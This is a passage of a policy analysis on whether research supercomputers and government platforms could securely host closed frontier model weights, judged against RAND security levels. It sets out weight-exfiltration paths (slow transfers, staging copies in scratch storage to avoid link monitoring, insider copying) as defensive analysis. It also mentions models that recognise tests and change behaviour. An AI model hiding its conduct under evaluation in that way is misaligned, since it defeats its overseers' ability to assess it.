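Slowing the connection to one megabit a second would force a thief to keep the transfer going unnoticed through 93 one-day jobs, because Isambard-AI stops every job after 24 hours. That would give defenders time to notice the theft, but only a cap on the total data sent out would make it impractical. The slower connection would still fall far short of SL3. It could carry out nearly four full copies of the weights in a year, while RAND's example cap of one gigabyte a year averages about 250 bits a second.

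Such a limit would also have to cover every way out, because if it applied only to compute nodes, a thief could copy the files out through a login node. BriCS allows each login session only one processor core and four gibibytes of memory, and warns that the system is likely to kill large copies. These restrictions are meant to keep the nodes responsive, though, and a patient thief could send the model in small pieces.

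The model is also too large for a single node. BriCS's *System Specifications* lists 96 gigabytes of GPU memory per chip, so a node with four chips has 384 gigabytes. Adding the CPUs' usable memory brings this to 844 gigabytes, which is still too little. Running the model entirely in GPU memory takes three nodes and leaves about 150 gigabytes for activations and other working data.

The weights must therefore travel from the shared storage across the internal network to at least two nodes, and the centre has to protect all three. Each node has four 200-gigabit-per-second network cards, so the hardware could in principle move the whole model to another part of the machine in about ten seconds.

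Every user also has five tebibytes of temporary storage, enough for five copies of the weights. A thief could copy the weights there first and send them out slowly later. The copying might look like a normal job loading its model, so defenders who monitored only the outside link would have one chance to catch the theft instead of two.

### What developers have given NAIRR

AI companies' contributions to NAIRR suggest what they are currently comfortable with. NSF lists these from the leading developers:

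- OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts, and up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions.
- Anthropic offered API access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change.
- Microsoft offered $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud, along with access to leading models, including OpenAI's.
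- Meta offered to collaborate on research with its Llama models, whose weights outsiders can already download under a licence.

None of these contributions puts closed weights on a public machine. NSF's *NAIRR Tri Fold Brochure* likewise separates open models, which are readily available through the portal, from certain other models, which are available through an API. In February 2026, UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* still described access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as API credits.

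Developers have become far more generous elsewhere, but they still give the same kinds of support. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that 11 companies promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October 2026 to a consortium supporting the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. OpenAI's share was $200 million, 160 times its original offer to NAIRR. Wilkinson does not mention any weights.

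This does not prove that developers would refuse a deposit. NAIRR may never have asked for one, and it had no suitable place to put the weights. Developers let some organisations host their models. OpenAI's models run on Microsoft's cloud, and Hazell notes that Anthropic's have been available through AWS. But those hosts are large cloud companies with big security teams and a commercial relationship with the developer. A university supercomputer would have to offer similar protection, and the developer would not get the sales that make the risk worthwhile.

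### Which level each service could claim

The RAND levels below are inferences from the published documents. RAND has not rated the programmes, and none appears to claim a level.

**Isambard-AI** could plausibly meet SL1 and much of SL2. Its login system and monitoring look strong enough for SL2, but SL2 also requires encryption in storage and in transit, and testing of the defences by outside experts. Bristol planned work on both in 2024 and may have finished it since. A certificate or a short public statement would settle much of the doubt.

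**NAIRR** as a whole could claim SL1 at most, because it has no common security standard that providers must meet. Some providers are probably much more secure. A well-configured commercial cloud could plausibly reach SL2, and one with dedicated machines could meet parts of SL3.

**The AI factories**, taken as a network, could also claim SL1 at most. Even SL1 is uncertain, because it includes multifactor login, which the TGCC's user policy does not mention. Cyfronet's certificates and separated storage make SL2 plausible there, although neither certificate corresponds to a RAND level.

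A developer could therefore reasonably consider placing a retired model that needs only SL2 on Isambard-AI, or with one of the better NAIRR providers or EuroHPC centres, once the host had answered its questions about encryption and testing. Developers should not put closed frontier weights on any of the ordinary services. Better encryption and monitoring would make these services safer for everyone, but could not bring them to SL3, because SL3 requires that the machines holding the weights serve no other organisations.

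## What protected tiers already exist on research supercomputers?

Several supercomputing centres already run or are testing a protected tier, a service with stricter controls on or beside an open machine. Most of these tiers are for medical data, but one machine, Venado at Los Alamos National Laboratory, runs a closed model from OpenAI.

| Tier | What it protects | Mainly against | Can users run their own code? | Status |
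|---|---|---|---|---|
| CITADEL, Oak Ridge | Health records, personal data, arms-related technical data | Other users and outside intruders | Yes | In use |
| Secure environment on TSCC, San Diego | Genetic and health data | Other users and outside intruders | Probably, since it is a general research cluster | In use since 2026 |
| FRIDGE, Bristol and Cambridge | Health data | Other users and outside intruders | Yes, in approved containers | Trial |
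| Trusted computing environment, CSCS | Patient data and private models | Other users and the centre's own staff | Yes, and the data's owner runs all the software | Awaiting certification in 2026 |
| Venado, Los Alamos | Nuclear weapons research | Foreign intelligence services | Not publicly known for work on the OpenAI model | In use |

### CITADEL at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee developed CITADEL for the Million Veteran Program, which collects genetic and health data from US military veterans. The laboratory later opened CITADEL to other sponsors and kinds of data, including technical data covered by US arms regulations. It now runs on Frontier, a supercomputer with 9,856 nodes.

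There is no separate cluster for protected work. Any Frontier node can switch into a protected mode for one job and then go back to ordinary users. OLCF's *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)*, a guide from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Frontier, describes the process:

1. Reviewers assess the project's science and check whether export-control rules apply. Each member then gets a username that works only for that project.
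2. The member connects from an approved internet address, with a security token as a second login factor. The login node serves only protected projects and cannot reach the internet.
3. The member submits the job to a separate queue.
4. The chosen nodes reboot into a system image that restricts their connections and can reach only the protected storage, called Arx2.
5. When the job ends, the nodes reboot again to clear their memory.
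6. The member moves the results out through dedicated transfer servers, usually with Globus, a file-transfer service.

The address check can be fairly coarse because a project may register a whole range of addresses, such as a university network's. Fuson (2023) adds in *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)* that the project's leader must approve the addresses.

Arx, the system before Arx2, held 3 petabytes in October 2023. Arx2 started with 18 petabytes in December 2024 and reached 32 in August 2025, when engineers added a cabinet from a retired system. That is enough for 16,000 copies of the two-terabyte example model. OLCF says that Arx2 encrypts data from end to end and uses an external key manager, which keeps the keys outside the storage system, so a thief who took only the disks could not read the data. Staff also lock the storage cabinets.

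Two projects were using protected patient data on Frontier in December 2025. One, with the National Cancer Institute, trains language models to classify cancer pathology reports, up to 18 times faster than traditional methods. The other is the Million Veteran Program, which looks for links between genes and disease in data from more than a million people.

CITADEL has also had more outside scrutiny than most research systems. According to OLCF, a red team tested it, and Oak Ridge's chief information security officer approved it after months of evaluation. It has third-party accreditation, though OLCF does not name the accreditor or the standard.

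CITADEL would be fairly convenient for the researcher studying false statements. It has the same compilers and software as ordinary Frontier, so most code would run unchanged. The researcher could not download packages during a job, but OLCF can set up a folder that is writable from ordinary Frontier and read-only from inside CITADEL. The researcher could use this folder to bring in new code, but not to take the weights out.

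This would protect a deposited model well against Frontier's other users. Someone who took over an ordinary account, or even an ordinary node, would find no connection to Arx2. But members of a CITADEL project can read their project's files, run any code on them and transfer data out with Globus. A sponsor may impose its own rules on what leaves, but there is no known cap on the volume, so a dishonest member could probably copy out the whole model.

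CITADEL also does not meet SL3's rule on dedicated machines. Oak Ridge let protected jobs run on any node so that they could use the whole machine rather than a small separate cluster. Rebooting a node removes data left in its memory but does not necessarily undo an attack on its firmware.

### San Diego's federal standard

*SDSC System Launches Secure Environment for NIH Controlled Access Data Research* (Bruch, 2026) announces a protected environment on San Diego's campus cluster, the Triton Shared Computing Cluster (TSCC). The environment meets NIST SP 800-171, the federal security requirements for organisations outside the government that hold controlled unclassified information. NIH requires the same standard for its controlled-access data, such as the genetic datasets in the dbGaP database.

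A researcher's institution has to attest to NIH that the computing environment complies. In practice, the campus information security office or the health sciences IT department provides the statement. The attestation makes somebody responsible, but it is weaker evidence of compliance than an independent test.

In the protected environment, researchers can pay for time on shared nodes or buy their own nodes within the cluster. A developer might prefer to buy, because a purchased node could be reserved for one model. The centre would still manage the node, though, and SP 800-171 is not designed to stop the most capable attackers. NIST has a separate set of enhanced requirements, SP 800-172, for information those attackers are likely to target.

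San Diego has just brought one of its own clusters up to a federal standard. It also leads the NAIRR Operations Center and has to write NAIRR's security requirements.

Other universities' enclaves partly address the problem of infected laptops. *Secure Research Environments Series Design Phase* (Armbruster, 2026) summarises talks by four operators, including San Diego, about enclaves they built on commercial clouds. Users reach most of these enclaves through a virtual desktop or a private network. With a virtual desktop, the laptop mainly shows a picture of a remote screen, so it is harder for malware on the laptop to copy files.

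### FRIDGE on Isambard-AI

Bristol has tested a protected tier called FRIDGE on Isambard-AI. FRIDGE is a joint project of the Alan Turing Institute, University College London, Bristol and Cambridge. Trusted research environments are closed systems where approved researchers analyse sensitive data. Few have enough computing power for large AI projects, so FRIDGE extends them onto part of a supercomputer.

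*FRIDGE* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes how Bristol or Cambridge cuts a group of nodes off from the internet and the rest of the machine, then hands control of them to the organisation that runs the research environment. That organisation connects to the nodes through an encrypted tunnel. The project's goal is to show that this works for three large health datasets, including UK Biobank, a long-term study of 500,000 people.

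In the Bristol trial, the team reserved some nodes so that the scheduler could not place ordinary jobs on them, and kept the data on encrypted drives inside those nodes (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*). This setup is closer to RAND's idea of dedicated machines than CITADEL is, at least while the reservation lasts.

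The trial nodes still used Isambard-AI's fast internal network, which the team divided by giving each job a numbered tag. The switches deliver data only between endpoints with the same tag. In a simple attack, the team gave an outside container the tag shared by two others and tried to listen in on them, but the container could not open a connection.

The separation slowed the network only slightly. Small messages between nodes took about 3.1 microseconds instead of 2.2. The team attributes the difference to Kubernetes, the container-management software, rather than the tags. Large transfers still reached the network's full 200 gigabits a second. This is encouraging for supercomputing centres, which often worry that isolation will slow their machines, but the test was small.

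The trial also exposed a serious weakness. Jobs that use the fast network currently run with broad privileges on their node, which gives malicious code more ways to attack the node. Watson and colleagues write that this "undermines the intent of the isolation model" and suggest tighter controls.

They also used this set-up to host Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model, partly because users from the AI Security Institute wanted isolated places to run models. They loaded it onto two nodes and let users send it requests through a single address. A deposit would need a similar arrangement, with the weights on isolated nodes and researchers outside. But the test measured speed, and Llama's weights are not secret. The interface also returned only text, so the researcher studying false statements could not have used it to read activations.

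FRIDGE relies on the host's honesty. O'Reilly says the supercomputer's operator is legally barred from looking inside the protected area but could still do so in breach of the hosting agreement. He accepts that this may not be enough for highly sensitive data.

### The Swiss attempt to shut out the operator

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano is trying to keep its own staff from accessing users' data. *Beyond Pre-Training* (Conciatore, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes a "trusted computing environment", intended mainly for medical research, on the centre's Alps supercomputer. CSCS supplies the nodes, storage and network connections. The institution that owns the data installs and runs everything else, including the login system, and it alone holds the encryption keys.

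On Alps, each institution gets its own cluster on a private network, with rules that block connections to other users. The nodes have no disks, so nothing stays on them after a reboot. Institutions can also host private models, which matters in medicine because a model trained on patients' notes can repeat parts of them. The environment still needed an external assessment and formal certification before anyone could use it for real sensitive data.

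The promise covers data in storage and in transit, but a model must also be in memory while it runs. The centre still owns the nodes and presumably supplies the system image they boot from. CSCS (2026) itself lists the automated process that builds users' clusters as a supply-chain risk. An administrator who secretly changed an image might be able to read the keys or the weights during a job. The design therefore keeps the operator away from stored files better than FRIDGE does, but it does not fully protect a secret model running on someone else's hardware.

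If the AI developer took the institution's role in a deposit, it would hold the keys and decide who could log in. That would protect the weights but give up most of the independence that a public host is supposed to provide. An independent research body could hold the keys instead, but the developer would have to trust that body as much as its own security team.

### OpenAI's model on Venado

OpenAI has already allowed one of its closed models to run on a government supercomputer. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement to install OpenAI's latest reasoning models on Venado. The machine would serve researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, three laboratories that work on US nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* confirmed the plan and said Microsoft would help. On 28 August,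 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that o3, a model OpenAI had released to its customers that April, was running on Venado's own chips.

The laboratory's announcements are good evidence that the weights were on the machine, because a chip cannot run a model without its weights. They do not describe how the weights got there. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a Vox article (Keating, 2026), reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases, according to a passage quoted in a forum post, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

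Venado now runs on a classified network, but it may not have when the weights arrived. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), first published on 8 May, described the move as under way. The laboratory's August announcement says only that the machine had moved "earlier this year", while Vox dates the move to August. The weights may therefore have spent up to three months on Venado before it joined the classified network.

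Venado and Isambard-AI are both HPE Cray EX machines with NVIDIA GH200 chips, though Venado has fewer than half as many. An ordinary research supercomputer therefore has the hardware to run a closed model. Venado differs in that it is on a classified network, has the physical security of a nuclear weapons laboratory and requires its users to hold security clearances.

Venado is a weaker precedent for independent research. The laboratories use o3 as a tool for problems such as how plutonium ages, so they may never need to examine its internals. The public accounts do not say whether researchers can run their own code on the weights or only send prompts. Few academics could get access to a classified network, and it would be even harder for a doctoral student from a country that is not a US ally.

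### Why weights need different protection from health records

A leak of medical records or of a model can't be undone. The harm from leaked records grows with the number of patients involved, so a centre that stops a theft halfway has protected about half of them. A small fragment of a model is usually of little use, but one theft of a full copy gives the thief everything the developer was trying to protect, even if the host has stopped a hundred earlier attempts.

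Model weights are also much larger than health records, so a cap on outgoing data protects them much better. A file with a name and a diagnosis for each of a million patients might take up 200 megabytes. RAND's example cap for the two-terabyte model, at most 2 gigabytes a year, would let out ten such files each year, so health-data tiers depend on people checking what leaves. CITADEL and San Diego's cluster had no need for such a cap, but adding one might be easier than it sounds, since CITADEL already sends transfers through dedicated servers.

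Health-data tiers also assume that approved researchers are mostly trustworthy and may read the data. The usual worry is that someone will be careless, for instance by publishing a table that identifies a patient, or will look up a neighbour's records. Researchers who deliberately misuse the data have little to gain and could lose their jobs. But a foreign state or a competitor might pay an approved user millions for a leading model. States have stolen medical records too, so the difference is one of degree, but it is large enough that a host can rely less on signed agreements to protect a model.

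Fine-tuning adds another problem, because researchers often save many versions of a model as they work. Conciatore and colleagues warn of a "checkpoint explosion", in which nobody remembers which saved versions a project still needs. They put one saved version of a model with 70 billion weights at 140 gigabytes. Each version of the example model would take up two terabytes. Forgotten versions of an open model mostly waste storage, but each forgotten version of a deposited model is another copy that could be stolen.

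A health-data tier is still a useful starting point for a deposit. It has separate logins, encrypted storage and nodes without internet access, which would take a host a long time to build from scratch. It lacks a barrier between approved users and the data, and usually lacks one between the data and the operator.

### What confidential computing could add

Confidential computing, which RAND introduces at SL4, could provide much of the barrier against the operator by running the model in a sealed area of the processor. For a deposit, it would work roughly like this:

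1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the host, but keeps the key.
2. The host starts the approved software in the sealed area. The chip calculates a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a secret key built into the hardware.
3. The developer checks the signature and the fingerprint, a step called remote attestation. If both are correct, it sends the decryption key to the sealed area.
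4. The weights are decrypted only inside the sealed area, so an administrator who copies the stored files gets only encrypted data.

O'Reilly describes a follow-up project, TRUSTEE, that is evaluating confidential computing on current processors and GPUs and testing it on supercomputers. Confidential computing would close the gap that FRIDGE and the Swiss design leave open, because even an operator that broke the hosting agreement could not see the data.

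With this technique, the model's owner would have to trust the chipmaker, rather than the host's staff, with the weights. *Technology brief*, from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, says the operator is shut out only if the hardware fully meets its confidentiality requirements. A flaw in the chip could therefore expose the model on every machine that uses it. The brief also says that extracting the keys from the hardware would take considerable effort, which is more reassuring against a criminal than against a state. The technique's weakness against physical attacks also matters more here, because a host always has physical access to its machines.

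Speed may also be a problem. *Performance Analysis of Scientific Computing Workloads on Trusted Execution Environments* (2020) tested early versions on ordinary processors. AMD's version slowed down programs with irregular memory use, because it relied on virtual machines, which supercomputing centres tend to avoid. Programs in Intel's version gained little from running on many processor threads. These results are old and do not cover GPUs, so they are weak evidence of how a language model would perform today. The question was still open in June 2026, when *Confidential Supercomputing* (2026), a panel at the ISC supercomputing conference, debated whether the technique conflicts with what makes supercomputers fast.

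A large model makes this harder because it needs several nodes. Each node would need its own sealed area and attestation, and the nodes would have to encrypt the activations that pass between them. Both the main processor and the GPU have to support confidential computing, and the Grace processor in Isambard-AI's chips probably does not.

Confidential computing does not control what the approved software does with the weights. EOSC-SIESTA (2026), a European project on analysing sensitive data, says that sealed areas alone are not enough and that users also need to know, among other things, whether the code is safe. If the researcher studying false statements could run any program in the sealed area, the program could copy the weights into its results. A deposit would therefore need pre-approved research operations and a cap on output.

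## Where should a protected tier sit, if there is one?

Closed frontier weights would need a stronger protected tier than the ones built for health data. A public programme could set one up on part of an existing machine or in a separate facility. A government could instead hold the weights on a platform built for national security work. Or the weights could stay with the developer, and researchers could study closed models on the developer's own systems and use public machines for open-weight ones.

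### A partition of an existing machine

A centre could reserve some of its nodes and storage for deposited models, much as Bristol reserved nodes for health data in the FRIDGE trial. The researcher studying false statements could test code with an open model on the ordinary nodes, then run it with the closed model on identical hardware. The centre's engineers would already know the machine. Anderljung and colleagues' early proposal for a model platform within NAIRR would be compatible with a partition, though it doesn't call for one.

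Using a partition instead of a separate building saves less than it appears to, because both need the two dozen security staff that RAND recommends. Suppose the partition has 24 nodes, enough for six copies of the two-terabyte example model at four nodes each. Its 96 chips are worth £2.4 million at Bristol's valuation of £25,000 per chip. The security staff, at $200,000 each, would cost more than that every year.

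The partition would also share a network and administrators with the ordinary service. An intruder who got into the administrator network through the ordinary service might reach the weights without attacking the partition's own login. The centre could give the partition separate switches, storage and administrators, but that would mean building most of a second machine in the same hall.

Better technology might make a partition safer. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) announced a research programme on protecting weights, run by the science ministry, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. Its possible topics include controlling what passes between systems with different levels of trust, and detecting theft over the fast connections between chips, nodes and storage. A partition is vulnerable in both areas. The government also asked companies and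 researchers which protections they could practically add to existing systems and which they would have to build in from the start, so it evidently considered that question open in January 2026.

### A separate facility under the same programme

A separate facility would have its own site, staff and rules but the same funder. Scientists could still apply through NAIRR or the UK portal, and the usual reviewers could judge their proposals while a security team vetted the applicants. The NAIRR Task Force planned a facility of this kind, a secure zone with a specialised provider, for health records and government data. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (THINK Digital Partners, 2026) reports that the UK research centre CETaS has recommended secure sandboxes for testing advanced AI. A public programme or the government could run such a sandbox.

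The designers could choose chips that support confidential computing, install hardware that limits outgoing data, and omit any connection to the ordinary service. The facility would not need to be large, because at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights under RAND's SL3. Six copies of the model, each handling four six-hour jobs a day, could complete about 8,800 jobs a year, or roughly seven a month for each researcher.

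The biggest risk is that a public body builds the facility and no developer deposits a model. NAIRR's contributors have so far offered credits and API access, not closed weights. The programme could sign a deposit contract before it builds, but the model named in the contract might be obsolete by the time the facility opens. The programme could also spread the cost by sharing the guarded site with health researchers, although at SL3 the health researchers would need their own machines.

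### A government platform built for security

The main current example is the Genesis Mission, a US programme to speed up science with AI, led by the Department of Energy. President Trump's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) gives the department several duties that would help with a deposit:

- It must run the platform in line with its national security role, including the rules on classified information, suppliers and federal cybersecurity.
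- It must apply "uniform and stringent" data-access rules and cybersecurity standards to outside partners who use its data, models or computers. These partners must also comply with export controls.
- It must set up procedures that ensure the "highest standards" of vetting for users and collaborators.
- It must write standard agreements for sharing models.

These duties go further than the ordinary rules of NAIRR, Isambard-AI or the AI factories, but the order leaves the specific measures to the department. The order also requires a policy on trade secrets, but only for intellectual property developed under the Mission, so a developer could not assume that the policy would protect a model brought in from outside. The developer would still need a contract, because the order creates no rights that it could enforce against the government in court.

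The Institute for Law & AI considers the US Department of Energy well placed to contribute to sensitive AI work because it has national laboratories, supercomputers and experience with large scientific facilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* instead proposes housing such work in a stronger version of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models. The paper also warns that highly secure computing takes a long time to prepare.

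So far, the part of Genesis that serves open science, the American Science Cloud, looks much more like an ordinary research service. It is meant to give 17 national laboratories and 28 research facilities a common login system in place of dozens of separate ones. It also connects scientists to commercial clouds and frontier models, according to Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026). Users can log in with existing accounts from several laboratories, and project leaders approve access, according to American Science Cloud's *GM getting started*. Access is currently limited to teams in the first phase of Genesis funding that have approval to use the Model Access Gateway, which supplies AI models, according to the platform's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

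FedScoop reported that a video shown in July 2026 described that gateway as "Pick your model, generate a key and you are working". This resembles ordinary API access, where companies can keep the weights on their own systems.

Tuning models on nuclear secrets may eventually give the Department of Energy a different reason to want weights on its own machines. Its models team is to deliver frontier reasoning models tuned for the department and for its nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), according to the department's *Genesis Mission Models Team*. A laboratory could tune a model on unclassified data through a company's service, but tuning it on nuclear secrets would require a copy on a classified system.

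Venado already runs OpenAI's o3 on a classified network. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud for secret nuclear information, set up with Amazon Web Services. Thiergart and colleagues plan to map their SL5 standard to Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for clouds that hold secret information. A classified cloud may therefore need fewer changes to reach SL5 than a university machine.

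*The Genesis Mission has a security problem* (2026), an opinion piece in Washington Technology, argues that the national laboratories designed their defences when supercomputers did not need to communicate with commercial clouds or AI agents. Genesis connects them to both. But a deposited model would not need those connections, so the department could keep it on an isolated system.

The objection that few independent researchers could use a protected tier is harder to answer. The government would decide whom to admit, so researchers would depend more on it and less on the company. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that a small group of officials is increasingly deciding who gets access, on terms that outsiders cannot see.

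Funding is uncertain too. About 70 organisations have joined the Genesis consortium and industry has promised $2.5 billion in support, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). But both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft recommended about $468 million for Genesis work. A developer would want to know that funding to guard its model would last for as long as the model was deposited.

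### No deposit

The developer could instead build a research environment on its own systems. No outside host would then hold a copy of the model that it could lose, and the developer could fix a security flaw without waiting for anyone else.

RUSI's recommendations fit this option best. Hurel and colleagues want developers and outside evaluators to agree on names for access levels, common security practices and ways to learn from incidents. They do not propose a shared facility. They suggest controls including secure enclaves for work on weights, environments that block users from exporting data, and logins that expire automatically. They would also screen evaluators' staff and assess each evaluator's security before granting access. Developers would be responsible for the technical controls. Google, which supported the work, has an interest in keeping its weights in-house, but a public host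 would need most of the same controls.

The obvious drawback is the developer's control over who studies the model and how. It could even quietly provide a different model from the one it sells. There are partial remedies:

- The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits its signatories to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, including to a model's internals where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues point out that people disagree about what "sufficient" means, and the commitment concerns evaluators, not every academic.
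- A contract with an independent panel, like the one a deposit would need, could settle disputes over experiments and publication.
- A signed digital fingerprint of the weights could show researchers which model they are studying. The UK programme may explore ways to verify that a system runs exactly the approved weights.

The research environment would also have to offer more than an ordinary API. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that participants at a RUSI event in May 2026 considered API-based evaluations increasingly limited, partly because models can recognise a test and change their behaviour. Evaluators may therefore need to see a model's unedited reasoning and internal representations.

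Another objection is that the developers may not be secure enough. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that frontier companies' security does not match the capabilities of their most advanced internal models. If that is right, the companies should improve their security. It is a poor argument for a deposit, because the developer would keep its own copy and a thief would have two places to attack.

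Researchers could still use public machines for plenty of work on open-weight models, which need no barrier between the researcher and the weights. The Department of Energy has started a Genesis programme for such models with Arcee AI. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the gap has since narrowed sharply.

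The researcher could develop the whole study of false statements on an open model, then use the developer's system for a few days to check whether the pattern also appears in the closed model. The check is needed because results from an open model may not hold for a closed one. Working this way would avoid much of the trial and error inside a secure enclave, where it is awkward to do.

### What the choice depends on

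The options differ on four points. The table assumes that each host does the job well.

| Option | How many researchers? | Can they run their own code on the weights? | Which attackers could it stop? | Is it independent of the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | Up to 100 at SL3 | Yes, with a cap on output | Professional hackers; criminal syndicates if little is shared | Largely |
| Separate facility | Up to 100 at SL3 | Yes, with a cap on output | Criminal syndicates and insiders; states only if designed for them | Largely |
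| Government platform | Few, if users need clearances | If the government and developer agree | Possibly states, on a classified network | Yes, but it depends on the government |
| No deposit | Thousands through an interface, far fewer with deeper access | If the developer allows it | Those the developer can already stop | No |

A deposit adds little if the goal is to serve thousands of researchers, because only a restricted interface can safely serve that many people, and the developer can provide one itself.

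Many studies do not need the researcher's own code either. The study of false statements, for example, could use pre-approved operations. Erasing an activation pattern during one run does not change the stored weights, so it is much less dangerous than fine-tuning, although Hurel and colleagues class changing activations as write access, the riskiest type in their ratings. Someone inventing a new training method could not list every operation beforehand and would need an isolated cluster, supplied by the developer or a host.

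Depositing a model with a host creates a second copy, so an attacker can target either one. If the host's security is weaker than the developer's, the host becomes the easier target. Stronger security at the host does not protect the developer's copy. As developers improve their defences, the host has to keep up.

Independence is the main reason to accept these drawbacks. It matters most when a developer might block the research, for instance because the results could show that a profitable model is unsafe.

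### A model one generation old

A developer might accept SL3 or even SL2 for a model it has replaced but whose weights it still keeps secret, because those weights are less tempting to steal. The developer should judge the model by its capabilities rather than its age, however, because a generation may last only a few months.

All four options could still work in this case. A partition would be enough at SL2. At SL3, the centre would have to dedicate nodes and storage permanently and separate the network and administrators, so a small separate facility would probably be simpler. That facility would also be the best choice for researchers who need both independence and the ability to run their own code.

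A government platform would be secure enough, but its clearance rules would exclude many good researchers. That is a serious drawback, especially since the spies the platform would stop may no longer want the model.

The developer's own system would be the cheapest place to study false statements, and probably good enough. The best argument for depositing a model with a public host is that developers eventually switch old models off. A public host could keep one running for years so that other scientists could repeat the experiments.

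### A developer's newest unreleased model

The most capable states could target a developer's newest model, so the developer would probably want SL4 or SL5. A partition can't meet SL4, which requires a physically separate system. A separate facility built only to SL3 would also fall short. A new facility could aim for SL5, but it would take years to prepare and might need so much government help with vetting that it would hardly differ from a government platform.

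A classified government platform could still host a protected tier, but only for a small group with clearances. Even that would depart from RAND's SL4 rule that third parties never get access to the weights. OpenAI had released o3 to customers before the weights arrived on Venado, so Venado is not a precedent for hosting an unreleased model.

Timing also counts against a deposit. A June 2026 executive order provided for voluntary previews in which the US government sees certain models before release. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* gives the preview period as thirty days and says that nobody has publicly explained what the access involves. A NAIRR application alone can take three months, so the developer might well have released the model by the time a host had signed a contract, vetted the researchers and received the weights.

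That leaves the developer's own systems as the most practical option, provided their security is good enough for the model. Outside researchers would give up some independence, and only a few could take part. If the preview is short, the developer could screen those researchers in advance and have them test their code on an open model, so they could start work the day the new model was ready.
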